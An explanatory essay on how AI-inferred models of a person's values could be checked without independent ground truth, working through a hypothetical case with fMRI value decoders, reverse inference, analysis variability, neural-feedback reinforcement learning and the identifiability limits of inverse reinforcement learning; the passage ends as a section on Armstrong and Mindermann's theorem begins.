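# Validating AI-Inferred Models of Human Values Without Independent Ground Truth

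## What is being inferred, and why there is nothing to check it against

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to get machines to infer what people value, so that programmers do not have to write the values down by hand. The evidence can be what people choose or say, and in more ambitious proposals it includes recordings of their brains. The output is a value model, which is a description, usually numerical, of what a person values and how much. Researchers want such models because a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what acting well for that person means.

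An engineer can test a thermometer in melting ice because she already knows the ice's temperature. That temperature is her ground truth, a right answer known independently of the instrument being tested. Nobody has such an answer for a person's values, so anyone testing a value model has to use proxy criteria, which are observable substitutes for ground truth, such as a later choice or the person's own account of herself. How much a test loses by relying on proxies depends on where the inference can go wrong and on what exactly the model is a model of.

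### From scans and choices to a value model

Ana, a hypothetical woman with two young children and a senior job at an engineering firm, lets an AI system study her for a year. The pipeline, the process that turns her raw data into a model of her values, has five steps.

1. Record the scans and choices. The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain and so gives a slow, indirect picture of which regions are active. A log holds Ana's choices: the evenings she stayed late, the trips she accepted, the school plays she missed.
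2. Decode the scans. A decoder, which is a statistical model that turns brain measurements into an estimate of a mental quantity, converts each scan into a number, for instance how strongly Ana wanted the thing she was looking at.
3. Assume a choice rule, that is, a link from a person's values to what the person does, including mistakes. The simplest rule has Ana always pick what she values most. More forgiving rules have her usually pick it and sometimes slip.
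4. Fit a reward function. This is a rule that gives each outcome a number, meant to represent how much Ana values it. The software searches for the reward function that, together with the choice rule, best accounts for the log and the decoded scans.
5. Report a value model. The system turns the fitted numbers into something a person can read: Ana values status above time with her children.

Ana reads the report and denies it.

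The system may have found something true that Ana hides from herself, but each step also allows a more ordinary explanation. The log may cover an unusual year, for example one when her firm was laying people off and everyone stayed late. The decoder may respond to how strongly a picture grabs her attention, which job offers do whether or not she wants them. The choice rule may count each late evening as something she wanted, when she is just bad at refusing her manager. And several reward functions may have explained the data about equally well, with the fitting step selecting one for reasons unrelated to Ana.

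The reporting step can go wrong even when every earlier step went right. Suppose the fitted reward function gives Ana 3 points for each step up in professional standing and 2 points for each hour with her children. Since 3 is more than 2, the report ranks status first. But if we count time in three-hour evenings, the same function gives 6 points per evening and the children rank first, although neither Ana nor the fit has changed. The function contains a rate of exchange, with one step up in standing worth an hour and a half with her children. It doesn't support a ranking of "status above children" unless someone specifies how much status and how much time are being compared.

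### Where the question comes from

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which may differ from what they want now. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Four years later he turned to where the machine should get its information. *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, a repost on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates his original "Mirrors and Paintings" to 23 August 2008 and summarises the proposal as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them. Its stated reason is that people are not clever enough to program morality by hand with acceptable accuracy. In Yudkowsky's proposal, nanotechnology might scan the state of a brain without damage, or the machine might infer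 that state from behaviour with superhuman precision. Either way, the information would skip what he called the "noisy, blurry, destructive filter of human beings trying to guess their own morals".

If the method is designed to avoid relying on people's reports about their own values because they are noisy, those reports cannot very well be the standard for judging whether the method worked.

In a LessWrong thread from about early 2011, a commenter who had worked in software testing suggested that an AI should learn human values over a long training period, by asking people questions and running the kind of experiments that psychologists and game theorists run. The thread's opening post, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, summarized the philosopher's 2010 journal article on machines of greater than human intelligence and how to give them acceptable values. Someone replied to the tester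 with a link to "Mirrors and Paintings". The tester then asked how anyone could become convinced that an AI had learned more about a person's wants from a scan than the person knew by introspection, and how anyone could even compare the two without asking the person questions.

In the example, the AI tells the tester that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. His denial could be evidence that the AI knows him better than he knows himself, or the AI's claim could be a symptom of a bug. Ana's case presents the same dilemma.

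The replies in the thread did little to address this problem. One invited the tester to assume a perfect working simulation of himself, which he reasonably took as assuming the problem away. Another held that the designers should get the AI right on theoretical grounds and run tests only where tests are possible. The tester was more interested in a version of this in which one need only verify that the AI is a good scientist. He also divided the questions in a way that is still useful. What is right is a question for philosophy, what people believe to be right is one for psychology, how brains represent those beliefs is one for neuroscience, and whether the system has got any of it correct is one for quality control. He granted that he could have asked the same thing about inference from behaviour, so the objection applies to the whole pipeline and would remain if the scanner were dropped.

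The objection is weaker than it may seem, though. It shows that the obvious comparison is missing, but it gives no reason to think introspection is more accurate than the inferred model. Introspection has never passed an independent test of this kind either; people were just already using it. We can also still rule out some models without being able to confirm any. A value model on which Ana would trade her children's lives for a better job title is wrong, and we can reject it without a record of her true values.

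### Reading pictures from the brain

One part of the pipeline closely resembles a task that does have ground truth. Systems such as Brain-IT (2026) use fMRI to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. The experimenter shows a volunteer a photograph while a scanner records the volunteer's brain activity, and the software produces an image from the recording. The experimenter then compares the image with the photograph. People can disagree about how to score the match, since a reconstruction might get the colours right but show a sheep instead of a dog. But because the experimenter chose the photograph, they can make this comparison for every output without relying on the volunteer's opinion of what the photograph shows.

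No one put a known amount of regard for status into Ana's head at a known time, so when the decoder returns a high number, there is nothing to check it against. Good image reconstruction shows that scans carry a lot of recoverable information about what a person sees, which is some encouragement for decoding other mental states. But it doesn't help us estimate the error rate for values, because the system's accuracy was measured on photographs and nobody can make the same measurement for values.

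### Three things the report on Ana could be about

Inferred values are hard to check partly because "what Ana values" has at least three meanings. They differ in whether a right answer exists and, if one does, whether anyone could observe it.

Ana's values can mean whatever drives her present choices: the brain states that cause her to favour the late meeting over the school play. In this sense there is a right answer, because something caused the choices. But the causes, which may include habit and tiredness, need not take the form of one number per outcome. Nobody can observe them directly, but people can observe their effects, including what happens when circumstances change. If the firm stopped announcing who had stayed late and Ana began to go home at five, that would be decent evidence that recognition had been driving her.

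It can also mean what she says she values. Anyone can find the right answer by asking her, though her reply may vary somewhat with the wording of the question, her mood and her candour. In this sense, her denial settles the matter and the system is wrong. But the scans would then be rather pointless, since a questionnaire is cheaper, and Yudkowsky wanted to look beyond what people say they value.

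It can also mean what she would endorse after informed reflection. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions), lists the conditions in Yudkowsky's version. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does, and consider all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or more power to modify themselves. In the full proposal, the AI acts on the results only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would predictably want the same things. That condition matters for governing a world but doesn't apply when the subject is Ana alone.

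Ana might want the promotion because she believes it will bring shorter hours, and lose interest when she learns that it won't. Or she might realise that she has been pursuing it mainly to impress her sister, and give it up. In both cases, what she wants now does not settle what she values in this sense.

But nobody can observe the answer, because the Ana who has done all the reflecting does not exist. Her friends can give her a few more facts and see whether she changes her mind, but that is only a small step toward full reflection. It is also debatable whether there is an answer at all. Two equally careful courses of reflection might lead her to different conclusions, for instance because she considered the arguments in a different order, and it is unclear what would make one of those conclusions the real answer.

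So the report could be right about what drives Ana's choices, wrong about what she says she values, and neither right nor wrong about what she would endorse. Her denial directly contradicts the report only if the report was about what she says. A developer who never specifies which meaning of "values" is intended can defend nearly any output by switching to one that the latest evidence doesn't address.

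### Whether there is a fixed set of values to find

All of this assumes that Ana has one set of values, and that it stays stable long enough for someone to identify it. Some philosophers and alignment researchers doubt that. They think the considerations a person acts on shift with small changes in the situation, and that no list of priorities holds in every case because it always leaves out some relevant feature. Ana may put work first in the month before a promotion decision, except on the evening of a birthday, and put the children first in August. She might fairly reject the question of which ordering is really hers.

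Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in their book *The Pursuit of Happiness*, give a formal treatment of a related case with two people in it. Alice and Bob both want the last biscuit. Bob puts his enjoyment at 3.5 units and Alice puts hers at 1, which settles nothing, since his unit and hers may be of different sizes. Narens and Skyrms have each of them compare the distance between best and worst outcomes for the two parties. From Alice's side, with $u$ as her utility function (her numerical scale for how good outcomes are), the comparison is

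$$a_0 = \frac{u(A_{\max}) - u(A_{\min})}{u(B_{\max}) - u(B_{\min})}$$

where $A_{\max}$ and $A_{\min}$ are Alice's best and worst outcomes, and $B_{\max}$ and $B_{\min}$ are Bob's as she sees them. Bob has a ratio of his own, and the two may disagree. The model describes how they can come to settle on a common figure, and where they settle depends on where they began. Narens and Skyrms regard the result as a convention: a perfectly acceptable arrangement that could have come out otherwise, with no prior truth that it got right.

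Something like this might go on inside Ana, between the part of her that wants the corner office and the part that wants to be home for bath time, though that goes beyond the two-person model. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a single person as a series of past, present and future selves with differing values, so a decision has to give each of them some weight. If either picture fits Ana, the exchange rate in her value model records a settlement she has reached for now. A later settlement at a different rate would not show that the earlier reading was wrong.

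The opposing view starts from the fact that people talk of finding out what they value. Someone takes the job she always wanted, feels flat for six months, and concludes that it was never what she cared about. If she learned this, there must already have been a fact about what she cared about. She also treats her feelings much as people treat other evidence. If she does not enjoy music while she has flu, she blames the flu rather than concluding that she has stopped loving music, just as she would blame the aerial for a bad television picture.

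Critics of this view reply that she learned about the job. They say her values had not changed and the job turned out worse than advertised, while in other cases, such as the adult who finds her teenage creed embarrassing, the values did change. The more careful defenders concede a good deal of this. They claim only that the brain models the world as if its owner had values and tries to learn about them, which leaves open whether anything real corresponds to the model.

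The flu case is also harder than it looks. "She loves music, and the flu is interfering" and "she loves music when she is well" fit equally well with everything she will ever feel, so no further observation of her feelings could decide between them. This hardly matters for music, but it matters more for Ana, where the choice is between "she loves being with her children, and ambition is interfering" and "she loves being with her children when there is nothing to win at work".

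A middle position seems the most defensible. A person's values may not be fixed, but the ways she revises them can be consistent enough that she would end up with roughly the same values across a wide range of ordinary circumstances. A value model can then be right or wrong about roughly where her values would settle, but a single ordering with no conditions attached would be more precise than the facts support.

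The dispute affects testing. Suppose the pipeline runs on Ana's data in March and again in September and returns opposite orderings. If she has one fixed set of values, at least one of the runs is wrong. If she does not, both may be right, and counting the disagreement as error would then penalise the system for tracking her accurately. The dispute matters most for inferences about what she would endorse, because what drives her choices in March is a fact about that month whether or not her values are fixed.

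### What alignment researchers have assumed

Most published work on alignment does not address these choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two members of the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

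They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable. Most papers (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, typically a record of which of two chatbot answers a rater (a human, or sometimes another AI model) had picked, while 9% used principles. Utility maximisation, the assumption from economics that choices are meant to make a single score as large as possible, appeared in 87%. And 91% did not identify a particular group of people whose values the AI should follow.

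The raters often disagreed, which affects some findings more than others. Two raters agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines value. They agreed only 51.0% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%.

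The sample is also skewed, because all four starting papers come from work that trains AI systems on human feedback, much of it comparisons between outputs. Papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and a score to maximise. Smart and colleagues, who openly criticise the economic approach, themselves call the utility figure unsurprising for this reason. The 82% and 87% figures therefore don't represent everyone who has thought about human values and AI. The skew explains the 79% less well, because authors who train systems on feedback can still state what the feedback is evidence of.

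The anthropologist David Graeber, whom the review draws on, distinguished value in the economic sense from values in the sociological sense. Economic value is the degree to which people desire a thing, as shown by what they will give up for it. Values are people's conceptions of what is ultimately good or proper in life. Ana's year of late evenings is evidence about what she gives up, but her denial may well be about what she thinks is good. A developer who followed the usual practice in these papers would fit a reward function to the evenings and publish it as her values without defining the term, so it would be unclear what claim Ana was disputing.

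## Reading value from brain scans

The log of Ana's late evenings shows what she gave up. Her scans should add how strongly she wanted what she got in return, which the decoder estimates as a number. Unlike most of the pipeline, this step has been studied experimentally. The experiments mostly involve snacks, small sums of money and fruit juice, so much depends on how well their results generalize.

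### How to build a value decoder

To build a value decoder, researchers need brain scans paired with numbers for the decoder to predict. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, took these numbers from 14 people's bids of up to 20 dollars on foods, small non-food goods and pairs of these.

The bidding procedure was incentive compatible, meaning that participants do best by bidding honestly. In the usual version, the experimenter draws a random price after the participant bids, and the participant buys at that price if it is no higher than the bid. Someone who would pay at most 4 dollars but bids 2 may miss a chance to buy at 3, and if she bids 6 she may have to pay 5.

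The participants then went into an fMRI scanner on three separate days. Each of them completed more than 900 trials, choosing between an item (or a pair) and a fixed sum of money. Every trial $i$ yields a list $x_i$ of activity levels, one for each voxel (the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain), and the bid $b_i$ that the participant had already made for whatever was on the screen. Cross and colleagues linked the two with ridge regression, which looks for the weights $w$ and constant $c$ that minimise

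$$\sum_i \left(b_i - c - w \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the total squared error in predicting the bids. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, software given a brain region with hundreds of voxels could match the training bids by fitting noise.

To predict a bid for a new item, the software multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant $c$. If two voxels have weights of 2 and −1 and activity levels of 1.5 and 0.5, and $c$ is 3, the predicted bid is 5.50 dollars.

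Cross and colleagues held out one scanning run at a time, trained the decoder on the others, and correlated its predictions with the bids in the held-out run. Its predictions were better than chance in several parts of the prefrontal cortex. In some of those regions, a decoder trained on single items also worked on pairs, and vice versa.

### The decoder inherits the errors in its labels

Cross and colleagues call the held-out bids the "true values". They are true as a record of what people bid, which is probably good enough for studying how the brain prices a chocolate bar. But it matters for Ana that the decoder was only ever meant to predict bids.

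Suppose each bid is $b = v + e$, where $v$ is the item's true value to the person and $e$ is an error. Random errors lower the decoder's score, but with enough trials their effect on the weights mostly averages out. Systematic errors are worse. Suppose Ana adds 5 dollars to every bid on a family outing because she thinks a good mother would. If anything in her brain activity distinguishes family outings from other goods, the decoder can learn to add the 5 dollars too, which raises its score on the held-out test. A decoder that predicted $v$ without the extra 5 dollars would score lower.

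Yudkowsky wanted to read brains to avoid relying on people's guesses about their own values. A decoder trained on bids or ratings still relies on those guesses, because they are its training labels. A developer could train it on choices instead, but it would then learn to predict all of Ana's late evenings, including the ones she spent at the office because she couldn't say no to her manager.

People have little reason to fool themselves about snacks, so a developer could train the decoder on snacks, where the labels are trustworthy, and then use it on subjects where they aren't. This is probably the best argument for using brain data, but it holds only if the brain represents the value of a snack and the value of a promotion in the same way and on the same scale.

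The experiment with pairs is a small test of that requirement, and the results are mixed. The decoders transferred between items and pairs in some regions. But in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a low region near the midline behind the forehead, activity fitted the bids better after Cross and colleagues rescaled the bids separately for items and for pairs. Based on the group averages, a $4 food item is about 0.2 standard deviations above the typical item, while a $4 pair is about 0.4 below the typical pair. The vmPFC apparently responds more to this relative position than to the dollar value. Items and pairs appeared in random order, so the brain must do this rescaling from one trial to the next.

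This makes it hard to work out an exchange rate between status and time with children. If Ana's brain scores a job offer relative to other job offers and a school play relative to other family events, the two decoded numbers are on different scales and we can't subtract one from the other. The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem within either category, because correlation ignores scale. For example, a decoder that always predicts half the true bid gets a perfect correlation.

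The bids themselves also pose a problem for a value model that adds up the values of separate items. In the simplest model that Cross and colleagues fitted, the value of a pair was about 0.83 dollars plus 0.73 times each item's own value, so two 4-dollar items together are worth about 6.70 dollars. Pairs of the same item were discounted more steeply. Similarly, how much Ana would give for an hour with her children may depend on how many hours she has already spent with them that week.

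### Inferring value from an active region

A developer who distrusts the labels might use brain scans instead. If earlier studies show that some region becomes active when people value things, she could look for activity there while Ana thinks about the promotion and, if she finds it, conclude that Ana values the promotion. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference because the studies measured brain activity during a known mental process, whereas the developer infers the mental process from the activity.

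Russell Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) used Bayes' rule to show how much such a conclusion is worth. Let $V$ mean that the person is valuing something and $A$ mean that the region is active. Then

$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(A \mid V)\,P(V) + P(A \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)}$$

Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases of valuing and in 40% of other cases, and that before looking at the scan we put the probability of valuing at 50%. Seeing activity raises that probability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. That is some evidence, but a developer who reported "Ana values this" based on it would be wrong a third of the time. If the initial probability had been 10%, activity would raise it only to 18%.

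These percentages are invented, but Poldrack did the same calculation for Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language, using real counts from a database of published imaging experiments. He started from a 50% probability that a task involved language and found that activity in the region raised it to 69%.

Lowering the 40% would strengthen the inference. In an experiment where participants only price snacks, few other processes could explain the activity. If only 5% of the other cases produced it, the same scan would raise the probability of valuation from 50% to 94%. But when Ana looks at a photograph of her office, she may be valuing it, dreading Monday, or just recognising her desk. A trained decoder has the same weakness, though it is less visible, because its error rate holds for the mix of situations in its training data and may be quite different outside it.

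### Whether "value signals" are about value

Many studies have found brain activity that increases with how much people want things. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Mallio, Buoso and colleagues, 2024) reviews two meta-analyses of these studies, one by Bartra and colleagues and one by Clithero and Rangel. The first pooled 206 fMRI studies and found that activity in the vmPFC, the posterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum (a deep brain structure involved in reward) correlates with reward and subjective value. Activity in another network, which includes the insula and the dorsal striatum, correlates more with risk and with how much an option matters.

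The second pattern is a problem for a value decoder. A letter from the tax office matters a lot to Ana, but she doesn't want it. A decoder that picked up the "how much this matters" network would give high scores to both the things she longs for and the things she fears. Both meta-analyses also pool studies of valuation, so they help estimate $P(A \mid V)$, the 80% in the example. Estimating the 40% requires studies of everything else that activates the same regions. Mallio and colleagues also mention a 2021 experiment that challenged the standard reading of the vmPFC and suggested that the region may prioritise whatever information the task requires.

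The brain produces more than one value-related signal, even when people are choosing between things they want. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, had people rate consumer goods one at a time, choose between pairs of them, and then report how much they had liked each pair as a whole and how confident they were in each choice. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity. This method, electroencephalography (EEG), shows the timing of brain activity much better than fMRI does.

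Brain activity after the pair appeared tracked how much people liked the pair overall, and activity before the button press tracked how hard the choice was. If Ana were choosing between two holidays she would love, the first signal would be strong, but it would not show which one she prefers.

The artefact in the title concerns a popular theory of how people decide, in which the brain accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. Researchers thought they had seen this process in EEG activity that ramps up before a response. Frömer and colleagues showed how the ramp can appear without any accumulation. A burst of activity that always comes 700 milliseconds after the pictures appear will fall close to the button press on quick trials and well before it on slow ones. Averaging the trials aligned to the button press can then make the burst look like a build-up to the decision.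 When they re-analysed four earlier datasets, three of them on perceptual decisions, and modelled activity tied to the stimulus together with activity tied to the response, the pre-response signs of accumulation disappeared.

The same experiment found two signals related to value, so this doesn't show that value signals are artefacts. But it does mean that a decoder could predict ratings well from a signal that plays no part in producing the choice, which is a serious gap for a report on what drives Ana's behaviour.

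Testing whether brain activity helps produce a choice requires changing the activity and seeing whether the choice changes. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta and colleagues passed electric current through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the animals chose between juices. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in the predicted direction. A strong current disrupted both the valuing and the comparing, and made choices more erratic. These results are good evidence, which correlation alone could not provide, that activity in this region helps produce choices, at least between juices. They apply only to the first of the three meanings of "Ana's values", what drives her choices.

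A decoder can work fairly well on the same region if the electrodes are inside the brain. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, used recordings from two macaques choosing between pictures worth one to five drops of juice, with an average of about 28 neurons per session. Their decoder predicted over 70% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. More impressively, it beat guessing even when both pictures were worth the same number of drops, so the amount of juice couldn't reveal the choice. However, its target was the monkey's actual choice, so if the monkey picked the worse option by mistake, predicting that mistake counted as a success.

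### Seventy analyses of one dataset

All these findings also depend on how researchers analyse the scans. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS) as *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They scanned 108 people as they decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. They then gave the data to 70 research teams, who tested the same nine hypotheses and reported yes or no on each. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

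Most teams (84%) said yes to the hypothesis that vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows in one of the two groups of participants. Only about 6% said yes to the three hypotheses about the amygdala, a structure often associated with fear. Teams were more divided on the remaining five, with between 21% and 37% saying yes. Those five include the hypothesis closest to the textbook claim about value, that vmPFC activity rises with the size of the possible win, to which 37% of teams said yes for one group and 21% for the other.

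The teams disagreed partly about where to set the cut-off for statistical significance. Teams that gave opposite answers often had similar maps of brain activity before they applied one, and pooling the maps showed more agreement than the teams' conclusions did. A decoder returns a number without applying a cut-off, so it avoids some of this disagreement, but its output still depends on many earlier choices about how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the images and how to model the delay in blood flow. A developer could run the decoder on Ana's scans under twenty defensible combinations of those choices and report the spread of results. If the promotion scored higher than the school play in only eleven of them, the results would not justify telling Ana that she prefers the promotion.

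Three years before NARPS, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) worried in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* about the reliability of neuropsychology as a basis for AI systems' models of human values. They expected AI designers to use its findings as a first guess, which the system would then refine by watching people. If those findings don't hold up, the system starts out wrong and may act on the world before it learns better. So they proposed a systematic effort to replicate "linchpin" results, the ones that would most raise or lower confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate and debate candidates in an open, wiki-style process, perhaps starting with the dispute over whether emotions are evolved programs or largely products of social inference.

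The note is short and deliberately open-ended, and it contains no list of studies. The idea still seems right, with two qualifications. The NARPS teams disagreed even though they all had the same data, so a replication project that analysed each new dataset in only one way could miss the problem. And replication tests the link between scan and bid. It can't test the link between a bid and what a person values, however many laboratories take part. (Whether one person's scans give the same answer on two different days is a further question.)

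### Current systems and what they were scored against

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists learning the brain's reward functions among the ways neuroscience might make AI safer, and says that many of the proposals it lists are at a very early stage. Several groups have since built or proposed something similar.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), a Tufts University study, comes closest to a working feedback system. The researchers recorded 25 people using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the front of the brain to track blood flow. The participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two simple video games. In the watching condition, a competent program played until the researchers' software made it choose badly, and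 a decoder estimated the program's performance from the blood flow.

The decoder's average F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.67 for distinguishing good play from bad (chance was 0.50) and 0.46 for distinguishing three grades of play (chance was 0.33). The decoder had been trained on other data from the same people. On new people, the two-way scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, which is at or near chance. Calibrating the decoder with a fifth of a new person's data raised them to between 0.52 and 0.57.

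The follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to help train the simulated robot. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The decoded signal helped most when it adjusted the robot's running estimates of how good each action was. Adding it to the reward, where one would expect a person's values to enter, made little or no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so they do seem to come from the decoded signal.

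But the experimenters could score the decoder only against how well the robot was acting, which they controlled or could calculate, much as they know which photograph they showed in an image reconstruction study. Santaniello and colleagues assume that the participant judges the robot as a near-optimal program would, so someone who enjoyed the failures more than the successes would have the same labels as everyone else. They acknowledge that the labels may not reflect what the participant really thought.

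TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, works in the opposite direction, predicting the fMRI response from video, sound and text. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) built it with more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people and scored it by correlating its predictions with measured brain activity (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). On the dataset with the cleanest scans, its correlation with the group's average response was close to 0.4, about twice the correlation between the median participant's scan and that average.

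That is impressive, but agreement with the average doesn't qualify the model to read Ana, since the question is how she differs from other people. The model can adapt to her using up to an hour of her scans, which improves its predictions of her responses. Even then, TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive receiver and doesn't model decisions, as the technology news site The Decoder points out in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*. It can therefore predict a person's responses without the person wanting anything.

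An independent audit also shows that a good overall score can hide specific failures. The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, and the auditory cortex a map of pitch. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) looked for both in TRIBE v2's predictions. Strawa first tested the method on a stand-in model, where it recovered maps that he had planted. In TRIBE v2 he found no map of left, right and angle in the visual field, and no map of pitch, although the model placed its response to motion in the correct small region. The model averages its video features over space before it predicts anything, which probably explains the missing visual map but not the missing pitch map.

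Neuroscientists noticed that these maps were missing because they knew from decades of work where to look. They have no comparable atlas for value, so they could miss it if TRIBE v2 had lost something equally basic there. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that the predictions of models of this type depend on the pretrained components, the training objective and how developers align different people's brains.

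Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, comes nearest to proposing what the pipeline would need. Developers already tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the chatbot learns to produce answers that would be rated highly. Donoso would add a brain signal from the people doing the rating, and calls the result reinforcement learning from human brain. The training would maximise

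$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \alpha B\right] - \beta K$$

Here $R$ is the score that a model of human ratings gives to one of the chatbot's answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many requests and answers. The new term $B$ is a number from the rater's valuation regions, such as the vmPFC or the ventral striatum, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $K$ measures how far the tuned chatbot has drifted from a reference version of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that drift.

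Donoso argues for $B$ on the grounds that brain activity contains information that never shows up in people's behavior, and that some of this activity is automatic and therefore somewhat objective. The first claim is plausible. The second gives $B$ little support, because an automatic response may reflect overall liking or alarm, and Donoso's own survey of the vmPFC links that region to confidence as well as value.

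Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. If a developer picks the value that best reproduces people's ratings, the ratings are still the standard. If she lets $B$ override the ratings, she needs a reason to think $B$ is right when the two disagree, which the equation doesn't provide. Donoso also allows a second model to predict $B$ where nobody has been scanned. This would be necessary in practice, but much of the brain data would then be predicted rather than measured. The paper is theoretical, though it cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation.

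### How far this is from Ana

None of these systems uses a person's brain scans to infer the kind of values described in the report on Ana. The Tufts decoder estimates how well a robot is performing, TRIBE v2 predicts a response to a film, and Donoso's method has not been built. The closest match is still the decoder that Cross and colleagues trained on bids, which guesses what someone would pay for a snack.

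Suppose a laboratory applied the best current methods to Ana. She bids on snacks and trinkets, spends three days in the scanner, and gets a decoder fitted to her own brain. She then looks at photographs of the corner office and her children, and the decoder returns $14 for the office and $9 for the children. Taken literally, these numbers predict what she would bid for a trinket that produced the same brain activity. The office may have scored higher because it worried her, or because her brain had rescaled its value signals between the two photographs. Her choices might help narrow this down, although whether scans and choices together can identify a single reward function is a separate problem. The laboratory could also check the two numbers as it checked its predictions for snacks, by asking Ana to price the office and time with her children, but this would rely on her own judgment, and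 she has already said that the report is wrong.

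## Inferring values from choices

Even with a perfect brain scanner, someone would still have to interpret Ana's log. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward function to behaviour. Economists do something similar when they infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy.

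Some uses of IRL don't require finding the person's true reward function. A developer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept any reward function that produces good driving, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the harder aim of learning what people care about well enough that an AI can do better for them than they do for themselves. To do this for Ana, the system has to identify which of her choices were mistakes, and that information has to come from the choice rule.

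### What the standard choice rule leaves open

Among the choice rules that allow for mistakes, a common one in IRL is Boltzmann rationality. For two options, it gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the values of the options to the person, and $b$ is how consistently she picks the one she values more. When $b$ is 0 she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the better option. Under this rule, she is most likely to pick the worse option when the two are close in value. For choices with lasting consequences, researchers replace $R$ with the total reward the person can expect from then on.

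Suppose Ana can attend a late meeting (A) or go home (B), and she picks the meeting 73% of the time. Inverting the formula gives $b\,(R(A) - R(B)) = \ln(0.73/0.27)$, which is about 1. Her choices determine only this product, not $b$ or $R(A) - R(B)$ separately.

| $b$ | $R(A) - R(B)$ | What it would mean | Predicted share of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ana values the meeting more and is fairly inconsistent | 73% |
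| 2 | 0.5 | She values the meeting more by half as much and is twice as consistent | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | She values going home more and tends to pick what she values less | 73% |

Data from another thousand evenings would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between the rows. Checking the model's predictions wouldn't help either, because they are the same for all three rows.

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. If one $b$ applies to all of Ana's choices, doubling it halves every difference in value, so the rate at which she trades standing for time with her children stays the same. But $b$ may vary between work and home. If she picks the more ambitious of two projects at work and a bedtime story over the washing-up at home, each 73% of the time, then the same $b$ in both places makes the two differences in value equal. If she chooses carefully at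 work ($b = 2$) and is exhausted at home ($b = 0.5$), the differences are 0.5 and 2, so the one at home is four times as large.

The last row reverses her values. Researchers normally exclude it by requiring $b$ to be positive, which is sensible for most people most of the time. But this assumption could be false for some of Ana's choices. If she can't say no to her manager, she may well predictably pick the option she values less on the evenings when he asks her to stay.

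### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that neither a better formula nor more varied data is enough to infer people's values from their choices without further assumptions.

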